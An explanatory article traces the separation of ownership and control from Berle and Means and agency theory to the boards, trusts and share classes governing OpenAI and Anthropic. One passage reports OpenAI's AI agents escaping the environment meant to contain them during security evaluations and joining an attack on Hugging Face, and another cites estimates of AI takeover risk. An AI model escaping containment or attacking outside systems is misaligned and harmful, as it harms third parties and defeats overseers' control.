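# The separation of ownership and control, from Berle and Means to OpenAI and Anthropic

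## What did Berle and Means claim, and what did agency theory make of it?

The separation of ownership and control means that the people with a right to a company's profits are not the people with power over it. Adolf Berle, a law professor, and Gardiner Means, an economist, worked together at Columbia University and popularized the idea in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). They argued that shareholders owned the largest American corporations without controlling them. Economists and lawyers have debated the claim ever since. The idea now also applies to OpenAI and Anthropic, two AI companies whose charters deliberately give control to people who are not the main owners.

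A share gives its holder part ownership of a company, with a right to part of its profits and part of what is left after it has paid its debts. Most shares also carry a vote, which shareholders use mainly to elect the board of directors. The board hires and fires the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. Directors owe the company and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act for their benefit. In a public benefit corporation (PBC), a type of for-profit company, the directors' duty is wider. They must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of the people the company affects, and a public benefit stated in the company's charter.

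### How a board comes to choose itself

In *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, the study behind the book's statistics, Means (1931) attributed control to whoever has the "actual power to select the board of directors", whatever the share register may suggest. He gave a mechanical explanation of why the owners of very large companies often lacked this power.

As a company grows, it sells shares to more and more people, until nobody holds a large fraction of them. At the end of 1929, the largest shareholder of the Pennsylvania Railroad held 0.34% of the stock, and the twenty largest together held 2.7%. No director held as much as 0.1%. A shareholder with such a small stake has little reason to organise the others. She would have to write to tens or hundreds of thousands of people at her own expense, while the incumbents could charge their campaign costs to the company.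 If she won, nearly all the benefit would go to other shareholders.

So at the annual election she can ignore the vote, turn up and cast votes that count for almost nothing, or sign a proxy, a form that hands her vote to a committee. Management picks the committee, whose votes elect the board. Management can therefore "virtually dictate their own successors" while owning almost none of the stock. The nearest parallel Means could find was the Catholic Church, where the Pope names the cardinals and the cardinals elect the next Pope.

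Shareholders did sometimes revolt. In 1929 a minority group threw out the managers of the Childs restaurant chain, whom critics accused of trying to turn their customers into vegetarians. That year John D. Rockefeller Jr., with 14.5% of the voting stock of Standard Oil of Indiana, set out to remove its chairman, who had refused to resign. Rockefeller won with 65% of the votes cast, after an expensive public campaign whose outcome was in doubt until the end. Means placed the case roughly on the border between control by a large shareholder and control by management, and wondered whether anyone with less money and prestige could have won.

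Gardiner Means sorted the 200 largest American corporations outside finance into five groups by type of control. Together these companies held nearly half of all non-financial corporate wealth.

| Kind of control | What it rests on | Share of companies | Share of their wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-complete ownership | One person or small group owns about 80% or more | 6% | 4% |
| Majority | One group owns more than half | 5% | 2% |
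| Legal device | Special voting arrangements give control to a small stake, or to none | 21% | 22% |
| Minority | A large block, usually above 20%, attracts enough proxies to win | 23% | 14% |
| Management | No block is large enough to challenge the proxy committee | 44% | 58% |

The remaining 1% of companies were in receivership. Control was therefore separate from any large ownership stake in 65% of the companies, which held 80% of the wealth. This separation was most common in railroads and utilities and least common in manufacturing and other industrial companies, where it existed in 54% of companies.

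These numbers are less reliable than their later fame suggests. Means had reasonably reliable information for nearly two-thirds of the companies and relied on newspaper reports and "street knowledge" for many of the others. He called many of the percentages "careful guesses". He also traced control upwards through chains of companies, so if a management-controlled railroad held the dominant minority block in a second railroad, he counted the second as management-controlled too. That method is defensible, but it increases the management-controlled share in the bottom row of the table.

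### Control by legal device

Management control develops gradually as a company's shares spread among more owners, whereas someone has to design a legal device. OpenAI and Anthropic resemble the legal-device row of the table much more than the row below it, so the devices of the 1920s are worth describing in some detail.

The pyramid was the most common of these methods among very large companies. A person who owns just over half of one company, which owns just over half of a second, controls all of the second with little more than a quarter of the investment in it. Each further layer halves the stake again. The Van Sweringen brothers used a pyramid, with large minority holdings at some points, to control eight major railroads with combined assets of over $2 billion on an investment of less than $20 million.

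Other promoters kept control by giving some shares more votes than others. When Dodge Brothers, the car maker, issued shares in 1925, four-fifths of its common stock had no vote for directors. The bank Dillon, Read and Company controlled the $130 million business by holding 250,001 of the voting shares, an investment of under $2.25 million. At Cities Service, a utility group, the insiders bought a million cheap preferred shares with one vote each, while an ordinary share carried a twentieth of a vote. This gave them 27% of the votes, which was enough to control about a billion dollars of assets because the other shares were scattered over more than 450,000 holdings.

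The voting trust separated control from ownership most completely. Shareholders hand their stock to trustees, who vote all of it, and receive certificates entitling them to whatever the directors pay out. The trustees need not own any stock themselves. Courts at first held these trusts illegal, reasoning that a vote could not be separated from its share, but state legislatures later permitted them, usually with a time limit. Promoters found ways around the limits. At the Interborough Rapid Transit Company in New York, the trust agreement ran for five years, but the trustees could renew it five times without asking the certificate holders, for a total of thirty years.

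Means saw some advantages in the voting trust. Unlike other controllers, who could sell or hide their position, voting trustees held theirs openly, could not in practice sell it, and took on recognised legal responsibilities. He suspected that large companies seldom used voting trusts because people who wanted control did not want the liabilities.

### Whom should the controllers serve?

The separation of ownership and control matters because controllers' interests can differ from owners'. Berle and Means used an example to show that controllers gain more from self-dealing when they own less of the company. Suppose the people in control own 60% of a company and make $1 million at its expense by selling it a property. Their shares lose $600,000, so they come out $400,000 ahead, and the other shareholders bear that loss. If they owned only 1%, their shares would lose $10,000 and they would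 come out $990,000 ahead.

Berle and Means considered motives besides greed. Controllers might reinvest profits to enlarge their own power. Out of professional pride, they might also treat workers better than competition required, or make a better product than was profitable. Berle and Means acknowledged that such choices benefit other people, but still classed them as opposed to the owners' interests.

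The law required managers to pay attention to the business, be faithful to the corporation and act with reasonable prudence. Berle and Means thought these duties were the only safeguard a shareholder could enforce, and the duties had gaps. Most American courts of the time held that a director owed his duty to the corporation and not to any individual shareholder, so a director who learned that the company had struck oil could buy a shareholder's stock without mentioning it and keep the profit. If managers neither depended on shareholders for their jobs nor owed them enforceable duties, a share was merely "a piece of paper representing a capital contribution", and its value depended on the managers' good nature or self-interest.

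According to *Tracking Berle's Footsteps* (Bratton and Wachter, 2010), the book's last chapter offered three options. Society could leave managers unconstrained and risk "an era of corporate plundering", require them to act strictly as trustees for the shareholders, or set aside traditional property rights and require corporations to serve the community. Berle and Means chose the third, and hoped that control would develop into a "purely neutral technocracy" that divided corporate income among the groups with a claim on it.

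This reads oddly after chapters defending shareholders. Bratton and Wachter attribute the shift to timing: Berle began the work in the boom of the 1920s and finished it in the Depression, while advising Franklin Roosevelt's presidential campaign. They also stress that the shareholders' claim was to give way only once the community had worked out and accepted a convincing system of obligations, a condition that later admirers tend to omit. The technocrats were to carry out public policy set by a government, and nothing in the chapter allowed managers to decide for themselves what the public good required.

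The same condition explains Berle's quarrel with E. Merrick Dodd, a Harvard law professor. In 1931 Berle had argued in the *Harvard Law Review* that managers hold all their powers in trust for shareholders. Dodd replied the next year that he too wanted to stop managers from enriching themselves, but that public opinion was coming to see the corporation as having a social service to perform as well as profits to make. Berle conceded almost all of Dodd's social theory, though law students often learn the exchange as shareholders against society. He objected that nobody could enforce it. He answered that the law should not loosen managers' duty to shareholders until someone could offer "a clear and reasonably enforceable scheme of responsibilities to someone else", because without one, managers responsible to everyone would not in practice be accountable to anyone.

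Berle seems to have won this argument, at least on legal design, and the PBC shows why the argument has lasted. The PBC's balancing duty is close to what Dodd wanted. But under the statute of Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, not the workers, customers or members of the public whose interests the directors must weigh.

### What agency theory added

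Berle and Means had shown that controllers could profit at owners' expense, without giving a general account of what this costs or who pays. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, supplied one. They treated the shareholder as a principal who engages an agent, the manager, and delegates some decisions to her. Because the two want different things, the arrangement produces agency costs:

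agency costs = monitoring + bonding + residual loss

Monitoring is what the principal spends to watch and restrain the agent, for example through budget limits or pay schemes. Bonding is what the agent spends to guarantee her own good conduct, as when a manager pays for an independent audit to reassure investors. Residual loss is the damage from decisions that still go against the principal's interests despite this spending.

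A manager might want the company to buy her a $100 perk, such as a nicer desk. If she owns the whole company, the desk costs her $100, and she buys it only if it is worth that much to her. If she owns 10%, it costs her $10 and the other shareholders $90. She will now buy the desk even if she values it at only $30, which wastes $70. Berle and Means used the same arithmetic in 1932, and it applies to small perks as well as large frauds. Jensen and Meckling suspected that the most important conflict was over effort, because a manager with a small stake has less reason to work at finding profitable new ventures.

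Their more surprising result is that a founder who sells shares bears the entire loss in company value from the perks she later takes. Suppose she owns a company worth $1,000 and wants to sell 90% of it. Buyers foresee that after the sale she will take $100 more in perks, reducing the company's value to $900, so they offer $810 for their 90%. Her remaining 10% is worth $90, which brings her total wealth to $900. In general, if she keeps a fraction α and the company's value falls from V\* to V′, buyers pay (1 − α)V′ and she keeps shares worth αV′, so her wealth also falls from V\* to V′. She enjoys the perks in return, but she also has a reason to bind herself in advance, because a credible promise to limit them raises the price of her shares.

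Berle and Means saw the separation as a transfer of power that called for a political answer, while Jensen and Meckling saw it as a cost that informed people accept because outside money is worth more to them. Jensen and Meckling considered some remaining waste "perfectly consistent with efficiency". Their conclusion depends on buyers foreseeing how the manager will behave. If her aims change after the sale, or the company becomes something nobody expected, the existing shareholders bear any resulting loss.

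Jensen and Meckling's model makes two assumptions that bear directly on companies controlled through a legal device: all the outside shares are non-voting, and outside investors care only about money. They left valuing the right to hire and fire the manager to a future paper. Their model therefore puts a money value on the conduct of a manager whom investors cannot vote out, but does not address who should be able to remove her.

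In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) came closer to that question by asking why organisations of this kind survive. They divided decisions into four steps. They called the proposing and carrying out of a decision "decision management", and the approving of it and the judging and rewarding of its results "decision control", which is narrower than what Berle and Means meant by control. They hypothesised that where decision-makers do not bear the financial consequences of their choices, the organisations that last give the two functions to different people. For example, a chief executive proposes and completes an acquisition, while a board approves it and can dismiss her if it goes badly. If the board of a company with freely traded shares fails, an outsider can replace it by buying the shares or winning the shareholders' votes.

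Nonprofits lack that last check because they have no residual claimants, people with a right to whatever money is left over. Fama and Jensen thought there was a good reason for this, since donors would hesitate to give if owners could pocket the surplus. Having no owners does not stop insiders from misusing donations, however, and with no shares to buy, no outsider can take over the organisation and throw them out.

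For this reason, they argued, nonprofit boards tend to include few insiders as voting members and often choose their own successors, and their members are generally substantial donors who serve without pay. A board of insiders and their chosen experts can work tolerably in a company that faces takeover, but in a nonprofit it would give donors "little assurance against collusion". The self-perpetuating board that alarmed Means at the Pennsylvania Railroad is therefore part of the remedy here, though the remedy relies heavily on the members being mostly outsiders who give their own money and time.

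### Do the facts bear the thesis out?

Berle and Means made two empirical claims in 1932: that ownership of large companies was scattered, and that this harmed the owners. George Stigler and Claire Friedland tested the second claim in 1983, using data from the 1930s. They compared companies controlled by management with companies that had a dominant owner, and found no significant difference in executives' pay or in profits. Their result doesn't challenge Means's classification of companies, but it undercuts the inference that managers without a dominant owner were taking enough for themselves to affect the accounts.

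Harold Demsetz and Kenneth Lehn reached a similar result in 1985 with 511 American corporations. They found no significant relationship between the concentration of a company's ownership and its accounting profits. They argued that owners choose how concentrated to be. Large blocks are expensive in very big companies, but worth it where profits are volatile and managers need closer watching. If that is right, scattered ownership appears mostly where it does little harm, and a comparison across companies would find no gap even if agency costs were real. The study is therefore good evidence against a general decline in performance, but weaker evidence that any particular company could lose its watchful owners without harm.

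Clifford Holderness challenged the first claim in 2009. In a representative sample of American public companies, 96% had at least one shareholder with 5% or more of the stock, and these large holders together owned 39% on average. That is hard to reconcile with the view that public companies are owned by many tiny investors. But Means studied the 200 largest companies, where blocks are most expensive, while Holderness's sample included much smaller ones. A 5% stake also doesn't amount to control. Means usually required about 20% to treat a minority holder as having control, and he generally classed holdings between 5% and 20% as control shared with management.

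The legal scholars Brian Cheffins and Steven Bank surveyed the historical evidence in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?* (2009) and concluded that the American pattern was never uniform but that the separation of ownership and control remains the right starting point. That seems fair for companies whose shares carry ordinary votes. The number of large shareholders matters much less when someone controls a company through a legal device, since even a 39% stake gives little power over a board that somebody else has the right to elect.

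## Who has controlled OpenAI, and did control hold when it was used?

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. It had donors but no shareholders, so nobody had a right to its profits, and its board chose its own new members. The founders, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, announced pledges of $1 billion, but donors gave about $130 million over the following years.

OpenAI's managers soon wanted far more money. OpenAI (2019) expected to spend billions of dollars on computing power and staff, and knew of no legal form that would let it raise that much while still serving its mission. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. So it created OpenAI LP, a company that would take investors' money and employ most of the staff, and put the nonprofit's board in control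 of it.

### The capped-profit company

Investors and employees had a claim on the company's profits, but only the nonprofit's board could decide who ran it. In March 2019 the board had eight members, three of whom worked for OpenAI: Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the chairman and chief technology officer; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts.

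OpenAI was frank with investors about all this. A purple box at the top of the paperwork advised them to view the money "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI. Investors also signed an agreement that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake. The arrangement resembles the voting trusts of the 1920s, whose certificate holders also received payouts without votes, except that OpenAI's directors owed their duty to the mission rather than to investors.

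Investors' returns stopped at a fixed multiple of what they had put in, which was 100 for the first round. If an investor put in an amount I under a cap of k times, and her stake came to be worth V, the money would divide like this:

investor receives the smaller of V and k × I; the nonprofit receives the rest

An investment of $10 million could therefore return at most $1 billion, as TechCrunch pointed out at the time. If the stake were worth $3 billion, the investor would take $1 billion and the nonprofit $2 billion. If it were worth $900 million, the investor would take all of it.

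The cap changes an investor's preferences only when a plan might carry her stake past the ceiling. Below the ceiling she keeps every extra dollar, so she has the same reason as any other investor to want faster growth and earlier products. Suppose she can choose between a safe plan that makes her stake worth $150 million and a gamble with a one-in-ten chance of $3 billion and otherwise nothing. Without a cap, the gamble is worth $300 million to her on average, and she takes it. With the cap, it is worth $100 million, and she prefers the safe plan. The nonprofit gets nothing from the safe plan and $200 million on average from the gamble, so it has a financial interest in the gamble. Its directors were supposed to follow the mission and not the money, but the cap gave them no financial reason for caution.

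The profit cap also varied between investors and could rise over time. According to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor, and Altman said in 2021 that the multiple was in the "single digits". The Economist reported in 2023 that a rule change would raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a 100-fold cap would exceed 600-fold within ten years.

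### Five days in November 2023

By November 2023 the board had shrunk to six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever remained, along with Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company and had no board seat.

On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. They didn't need anyone's permission, and Microsoft learned of it only shortly before the public did. Up to this point, formal control worked as OpenAI had told investors it would.

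The investors could not vote the directors out, so they put pressure on them through the resources OpenAI needed. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and much of its cash. On 20 November, Microsoft's chief executive announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there, and the company made clear that their colleagues could join them. Other investors pressed for Altman's return, and Reuters reported that some were considering a lawsuit. Employees also had money at stake. Before the dismissal, investors had been preparing to buy some of the employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and that sale was now in doubt.

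About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, also signed. The directors had given almost no public explanation, so staff had little reason to side with them. By the night of 21 November, after appointing two interim chief executives, the board had agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a software executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined.

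The board never lost its legal control. The outgoing directors negotiated over their successors, kept one of their own on the board, and got Altman to accept an outside investigation and to stay off the new board for the time being. But by Means's test, the actual power to select the board, they had lost most of their control within four days. They could legally have refused a deal, but the company would then have been left with perhaps a tenth of its staff.

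People still disagree about why the old board dismissed Altman. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The firm found a "breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust" between the old board and Altman. It also found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman then rejoined the board.

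Toner gave a different account in an interview that May. She said Altman had withheld information for years, that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that he had repeatedly misinformed directors about the company's safety processes. Sutskever later testified that he had written the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If directors can't rely on what the chief executive tells them about safety, they have a problem of trust that matters partly because of safety. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's directors acted to stop a particular dangerous product, so there is little evidence for the popular story that they halted a frightening discovery. WilmerHale's finding deserves some weight, but the public has seen only a summary, and the directors who commissioned the review gained their seats through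 the settlement.

### The recapitalisation of October 2025

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit became a separate charity working on health care, education and science. In May 2025, after a public campaign and talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI decided to leave the nonprofit in control. The attorneys general had power here because a nonprofit has no shareholders to sue its directors, so American states rely on attorneys general for much of the oversight.

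OpenAI completed a revised restructuring plan on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the company became OpenAI Group PBC. The profit caps ended, and all owners now hold ordinary shares. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26%, then worth about $130 billion, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%.

| | 2015 | 2019 | 2025 |
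|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the profits | Nobody | Investors and employees up to their caps, then the nonprofit | All shareholders in proportion |
| Who appoints the directors | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit's board | The Foundation's board |
| Can investors remove directors? | There are none | No | Yes, within limits |
| When the mission comes first | Always | Always | In safety and security decisions |

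It is hard to tell whether the Foundation gained or lost money, because OpenAI has not published the caps. The Foundation used to receive every dollar above them, and now receives about 26 cents of every dollar, starting with the first. It also holds a warrant, which gives it a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The campaign group Not For Private Gain worried in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that this would give the Foundation a reason to favour speed over caution. That is a fair concern, though the old right to above-cap profits had the same flaw.

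The Foundation keeps control through Class N shares, a special class with the sole right to appoint the company's directors, and it can remove any director at any time. Not For Private Gain noted that a two-thirds shareholder vote can also remove directors, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, the other shareholders would need about 90% of the remaining votes, and the Foundation would still choose the replacement. The investors' new power is therefore small for now, but it will grow if share issues dilute the Foundation's stake. If that stake fell to 10%, removal would need only 74% of the remaining votes.

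The attorneys general attached conditions, and the agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI sets out the most important ones:

- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and may not weigh shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board and has an approval right over the company's actions in this area. It can halt the release of a model even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
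- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the company. At least one more Foundation director had to give up or forgo a company seat within a year.
- The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or a change in the company's mission.

Outside safety and security, the company's directors now balance the mission against shareholders' returns, as at any other PBC. OpenAI also gave up its promise to reserve AGI for the nonprofit to govern. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) argues that the leading AI companies all end up resolving such tensions in favour of money, whatever their legal form. The change from the 2019 structure to the 2025 one mostly fits that view. But the company's first proposal would have gone considerably further in that direction, and public officials with power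 over charities got it changed.

### Can directors monitor themselves?

When the recapitalisation closed, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI said it wanted to avoid "fragmented governance". The concern has some merit, because a separate nonprofit board would depend on the company for nearly all its information, a problem the directors of 2023 complained about.

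Because the two boards share members, the Foundation's power to dismiss the company's directors loses most of its force. Suppose the company's board approves a lobbying campaign that is good for revenue and bad for the mission. As company directors, its members may decide that the benefit outweighs the harm. As Foundation directors, the same people must then consider whether to remove themselves for having approved it. The agreement's remedy is annual training on the two sets of duties, which the company's own chief compliance officer helps to provide.

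The overlap does less legal harm in safety decisions, where both roles carry the same duty to the mission. Much therefore depends on what counts as a safety decision, and Not For Private Gain (2026) complained that OpenAI had not published how it interprets the phrase. Directors' outside interests are another problem. Altman is the only employee on the board, but *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign site, listed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held shares. Taylor, who chairs the board, runs a company that is an OpenAI business partner. These interests create the opportunity for self-dealing that Berle and Means warned of, but they do not prove that OpenAI overpaid anyone.

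Some evidence suggests that the safety committee uses its power. Not For Private Gain quoted Kolter's testimony at a May 2026 trial that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, had caused other delays by asking for more data, and had met no pushback. The quoted testimony gives no details, so it is hard to know how much those delays cost the company or whether it would have accepted a longer one.

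Control faced a harder test that summer, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped the closed environment meant to contain them during security evaluations. Around 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company fixed it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack.

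Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs, and it found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The committee's best-defined power is to stop a release, and these models had not reached that stage. Part-time directors can refuse to approve a launch fairly easily, but they can't supervise experiments that nobody tells them about.

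### Control at the end of 2026

Three people joined the Foundation's board in 2026. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run the banks Nubank and BNY, joined both boards in July. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led a team at OpenAI, joined only the Foundation's board in September, about six weeks before the deadline for it to have a second director who did not sit on both boards. That left nine of the Foundation's eleven directors on both boards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

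Christiano is an unusual choice for a company that wants to reassure investors. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) reported that by November Christiano had raised the one-year figure to about 10% and said that AI companies should stop some of their work on algorithms "right now". Christiano sits on the safety committee, so he has an opportunity to press the point inside OpenAI. But he and Kolter can't outvote the other nine directors, and his freedom to speak in public doesn't necessarily change what the company does.

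Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later sued to challenge the restructuring, accusing Altman and others of betraying the nonprofit purpose he had given money for. A jury rejected the $150 billion suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict left the 2025 structure in place, and the attorneys general remain its main outside enforcers. California's attorney general has opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack.

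OpenAI has also moved towards selling shares to the public. It filed confidential paperwork with the US securities regulator in June (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). Its finance chief told staff in August to expect a listing in 2027 or sooner (Dina, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, 2026). In September, Altman ruled out a 2026 listing, citing the work still needed on safety (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026).

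A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because the Class N shares keep their rights for as long as the Foundation holds them. Under the California Attorney General's agreement, the Foundation's board decides whether to give them up. Nine of the eleven people who would vote on it are also directors of the company the shares control.

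## Who controls Anthropic, and who can remove them?

Seven former OpenAI employees, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, and its stated public benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. It never had a nonprofit parent, so its founders could design its controls without bargaining with attorneys general. Those controls are a trust that elects most of the board and, since November 2026, a single share that gives the founders a majority in almost every other shareholder vote.

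### A trust without beneficiaries

*The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's 2023 account of the design, starts from the fact that only shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors. Customers and suppliers can negotiate with a company, but members of the public, whom an AI disaster might harm, usually have no contract with it. PBC status permits directors to consider the public's interests but gives them little reason to do so. Anthropic therefore let people with no financial stake in the company choose directors.

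Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped design the trust, described it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as a "purpose trust", which trustees run to achieve an aim, whereas an ordinary trust holds property for beneficiaries. Its aim matches the company's, so the trustees must balance profit, the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty in safety decisions, where they may not consider profit.

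The trust has places for five voting trustees, who serve renewable one-year terms. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and the trustees have chosen their successors since then. They must consult the company about new appointments. They can ask the company for information, though it may withhold some, such as confidential customer data. The trustees form a self-perpetuating board like the one Means described, but one level above the company's own board. They are outsiders, as Fama and Jensen recommended for nonprofits.

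The trust's power comes from a special share, Class T, which earns no money but gives the trust the right to elect directors. At first the trust elected one director out of five. That number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or as Anthropic raised $5 billion and $6 billion, according to the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*. The delay gave Anthropic time to correct an experimental design. The company then raised money much faster than the schedule had allowed for, including $30 billion in one round in February 2026. The board now has seven seats, and since that month the trust has had the right to fill four of them.

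The trustees have been slow to use their rights. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticised them in 2024 for leaving two trustee positions and a board seat empty. Paul Christiano, one of the trustees who had left, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Jay Kreps, a director the trust had elected, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in late October.

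Because of that vacancy, the trust's directors made up only half the sitting board for at least five months, although the trust had a majority on paper. Fried and Reiter's list of those directors differs from the one that the pseudonymous loops (2026) worked out partly by elimination in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, but each includes three of the six sitting directors. Under the charter in force that September, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

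### What the trust cannot do

Anthropic's trustees can advise the company and choose and remove directors. According to the company's prospectus, they have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The directors oversee the executives, who decide how Anthropic builds and releases its models.

It is less clear whether the trustees can stop a particular decision. The Wall Street Journal reported, in an article Bilanz published in translation as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), that the trust could block important decisions. But Fried and Reiter read the charter and found that the trust received five days' notice of certain major transactions, and that its consent was needed only for changes that would undermine its own power to elect directors. Their account is more specific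 and probably more reliable. If it is right, a trustee who objected to a merger would have five days to persuade the directors or replace some of them.

The trust also lacks anything like the power of OpenAI's safety committee to halt a release. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (*As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026) that he had not seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board on such questions.

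Under an earlier charter, the trust's majority on the board might not have been enough for certain decisions, which could require the approval of either 61% of the directors or the one director elected by preferred shareholders. Three directors out of five make 60%, and four out of seven make 57%, both just short of the threshold. Those decisions were listed in a private agreement with investors, so it is hard to know how much the rule mattered. It was no longer in the charter by September 2026.

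### The kill switch before the listing

Investors had one way to get rid of the trustees, which Anthropic called a "failsafe" and Fried and Reiter call a kill switch. Morley and colleagues listed three ways to change the trust's powers:

- The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board.
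- A sufficiently large majority of shareholders could act without the trustees' consent.

The majority needed for shareholders to act alone rose over time, on the theory that the design would need fewer corrections while the technology became more dangerous. Anthropic did not publish the required majority.

The exact threshold mattered because the founders were also shareholders. In February 2026, the seven founders each owned a little under 2% of the company, about 13% in total. To block the switch, they would need allies with just over 2% if the threshold were 85%, or just over 12% if it were 75%. Fried and Reiter saw that founders willing to sacrifice profit could make the switch difficult or impossible to use. They expected this power to shrink as Anthropic issued more shares.

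The charter seems to have protected the trust better than the trust agreement did. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, changing the trust's rights in the charter required a shareholder vote and the approval of 75% of the board. On a board of seven, that meant six directors, including at least three of the trust's four. loops found nothing in the September 2026 charter that let shareholders override the trust, and concluded that the override must be in the trust agreement. Anthropic had still not disclosed the trust's terms on 22 October, a few weeks before it offered shares to the public.

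### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Investors paid about $119.5 billion in the public offering and a simultaneous private sale to seven technology companies, according to Anthropic (2026).

The company now has five classes of shares, which it described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the October prospectus.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | What it earns |
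|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders, among others | One vote per share on general matters, 49.9% of the total between them | A full share of profits |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | The same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of four of the seven directors | Nothing |
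| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | Nothing |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | Nothing |

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%. Both hold Class N shares, which carry no general vote, though Means would have suspected minority control from blocks of that size. If either company sells its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally convert to Class A shares, but the buyer gets only part of the 49.9% of the vote that is split among many shareholders.

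Anthropic cannot dilute the founders' single Class F share by issuing more stock. The founders also vote their own Class A shares, so together they start with more than 50.1% of the vote. The Founder LLC holds the Class F share, and its members decide by majority how to vote it. While all seven founders remain members, any four who agree control the general vote. If the members cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if Class A holders split 60 to 40 over a proposal while the founders are deadlocked, the Class F votes also split 60 to 40, so the Class A holders decide the matter.

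Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the share lapses once the number of founders in the LLC has been below three for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date.

### The gap between ownership and control

Each founder owned about 240 million Class A shares at the time of the October filing. A charitable fund that Anthropic had set up held 846.8 million Class N shares. Lichtenberg put that at about 5% of the company, which implies roughly 17 billion shares in all. The seven founders therefore owned about 10%:

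7 × 240 million ÷ 17 billion ≈ 9.9%

Each has pledged to give away 80% of this stake. That would leave them with 48 million shares each and about 2% of the company together, while the Class F share would still carry 50.1% of the general vote. The listing added about 1.4 billion new shares, which reduces their combined stake to roughly 9% before the donations and 1.8% after them. These estimates are probably close, because a total of 18.4 billion shares at the offer price of $83 would be worth about $1.5 trillion, the valuation that Reuters had expected.

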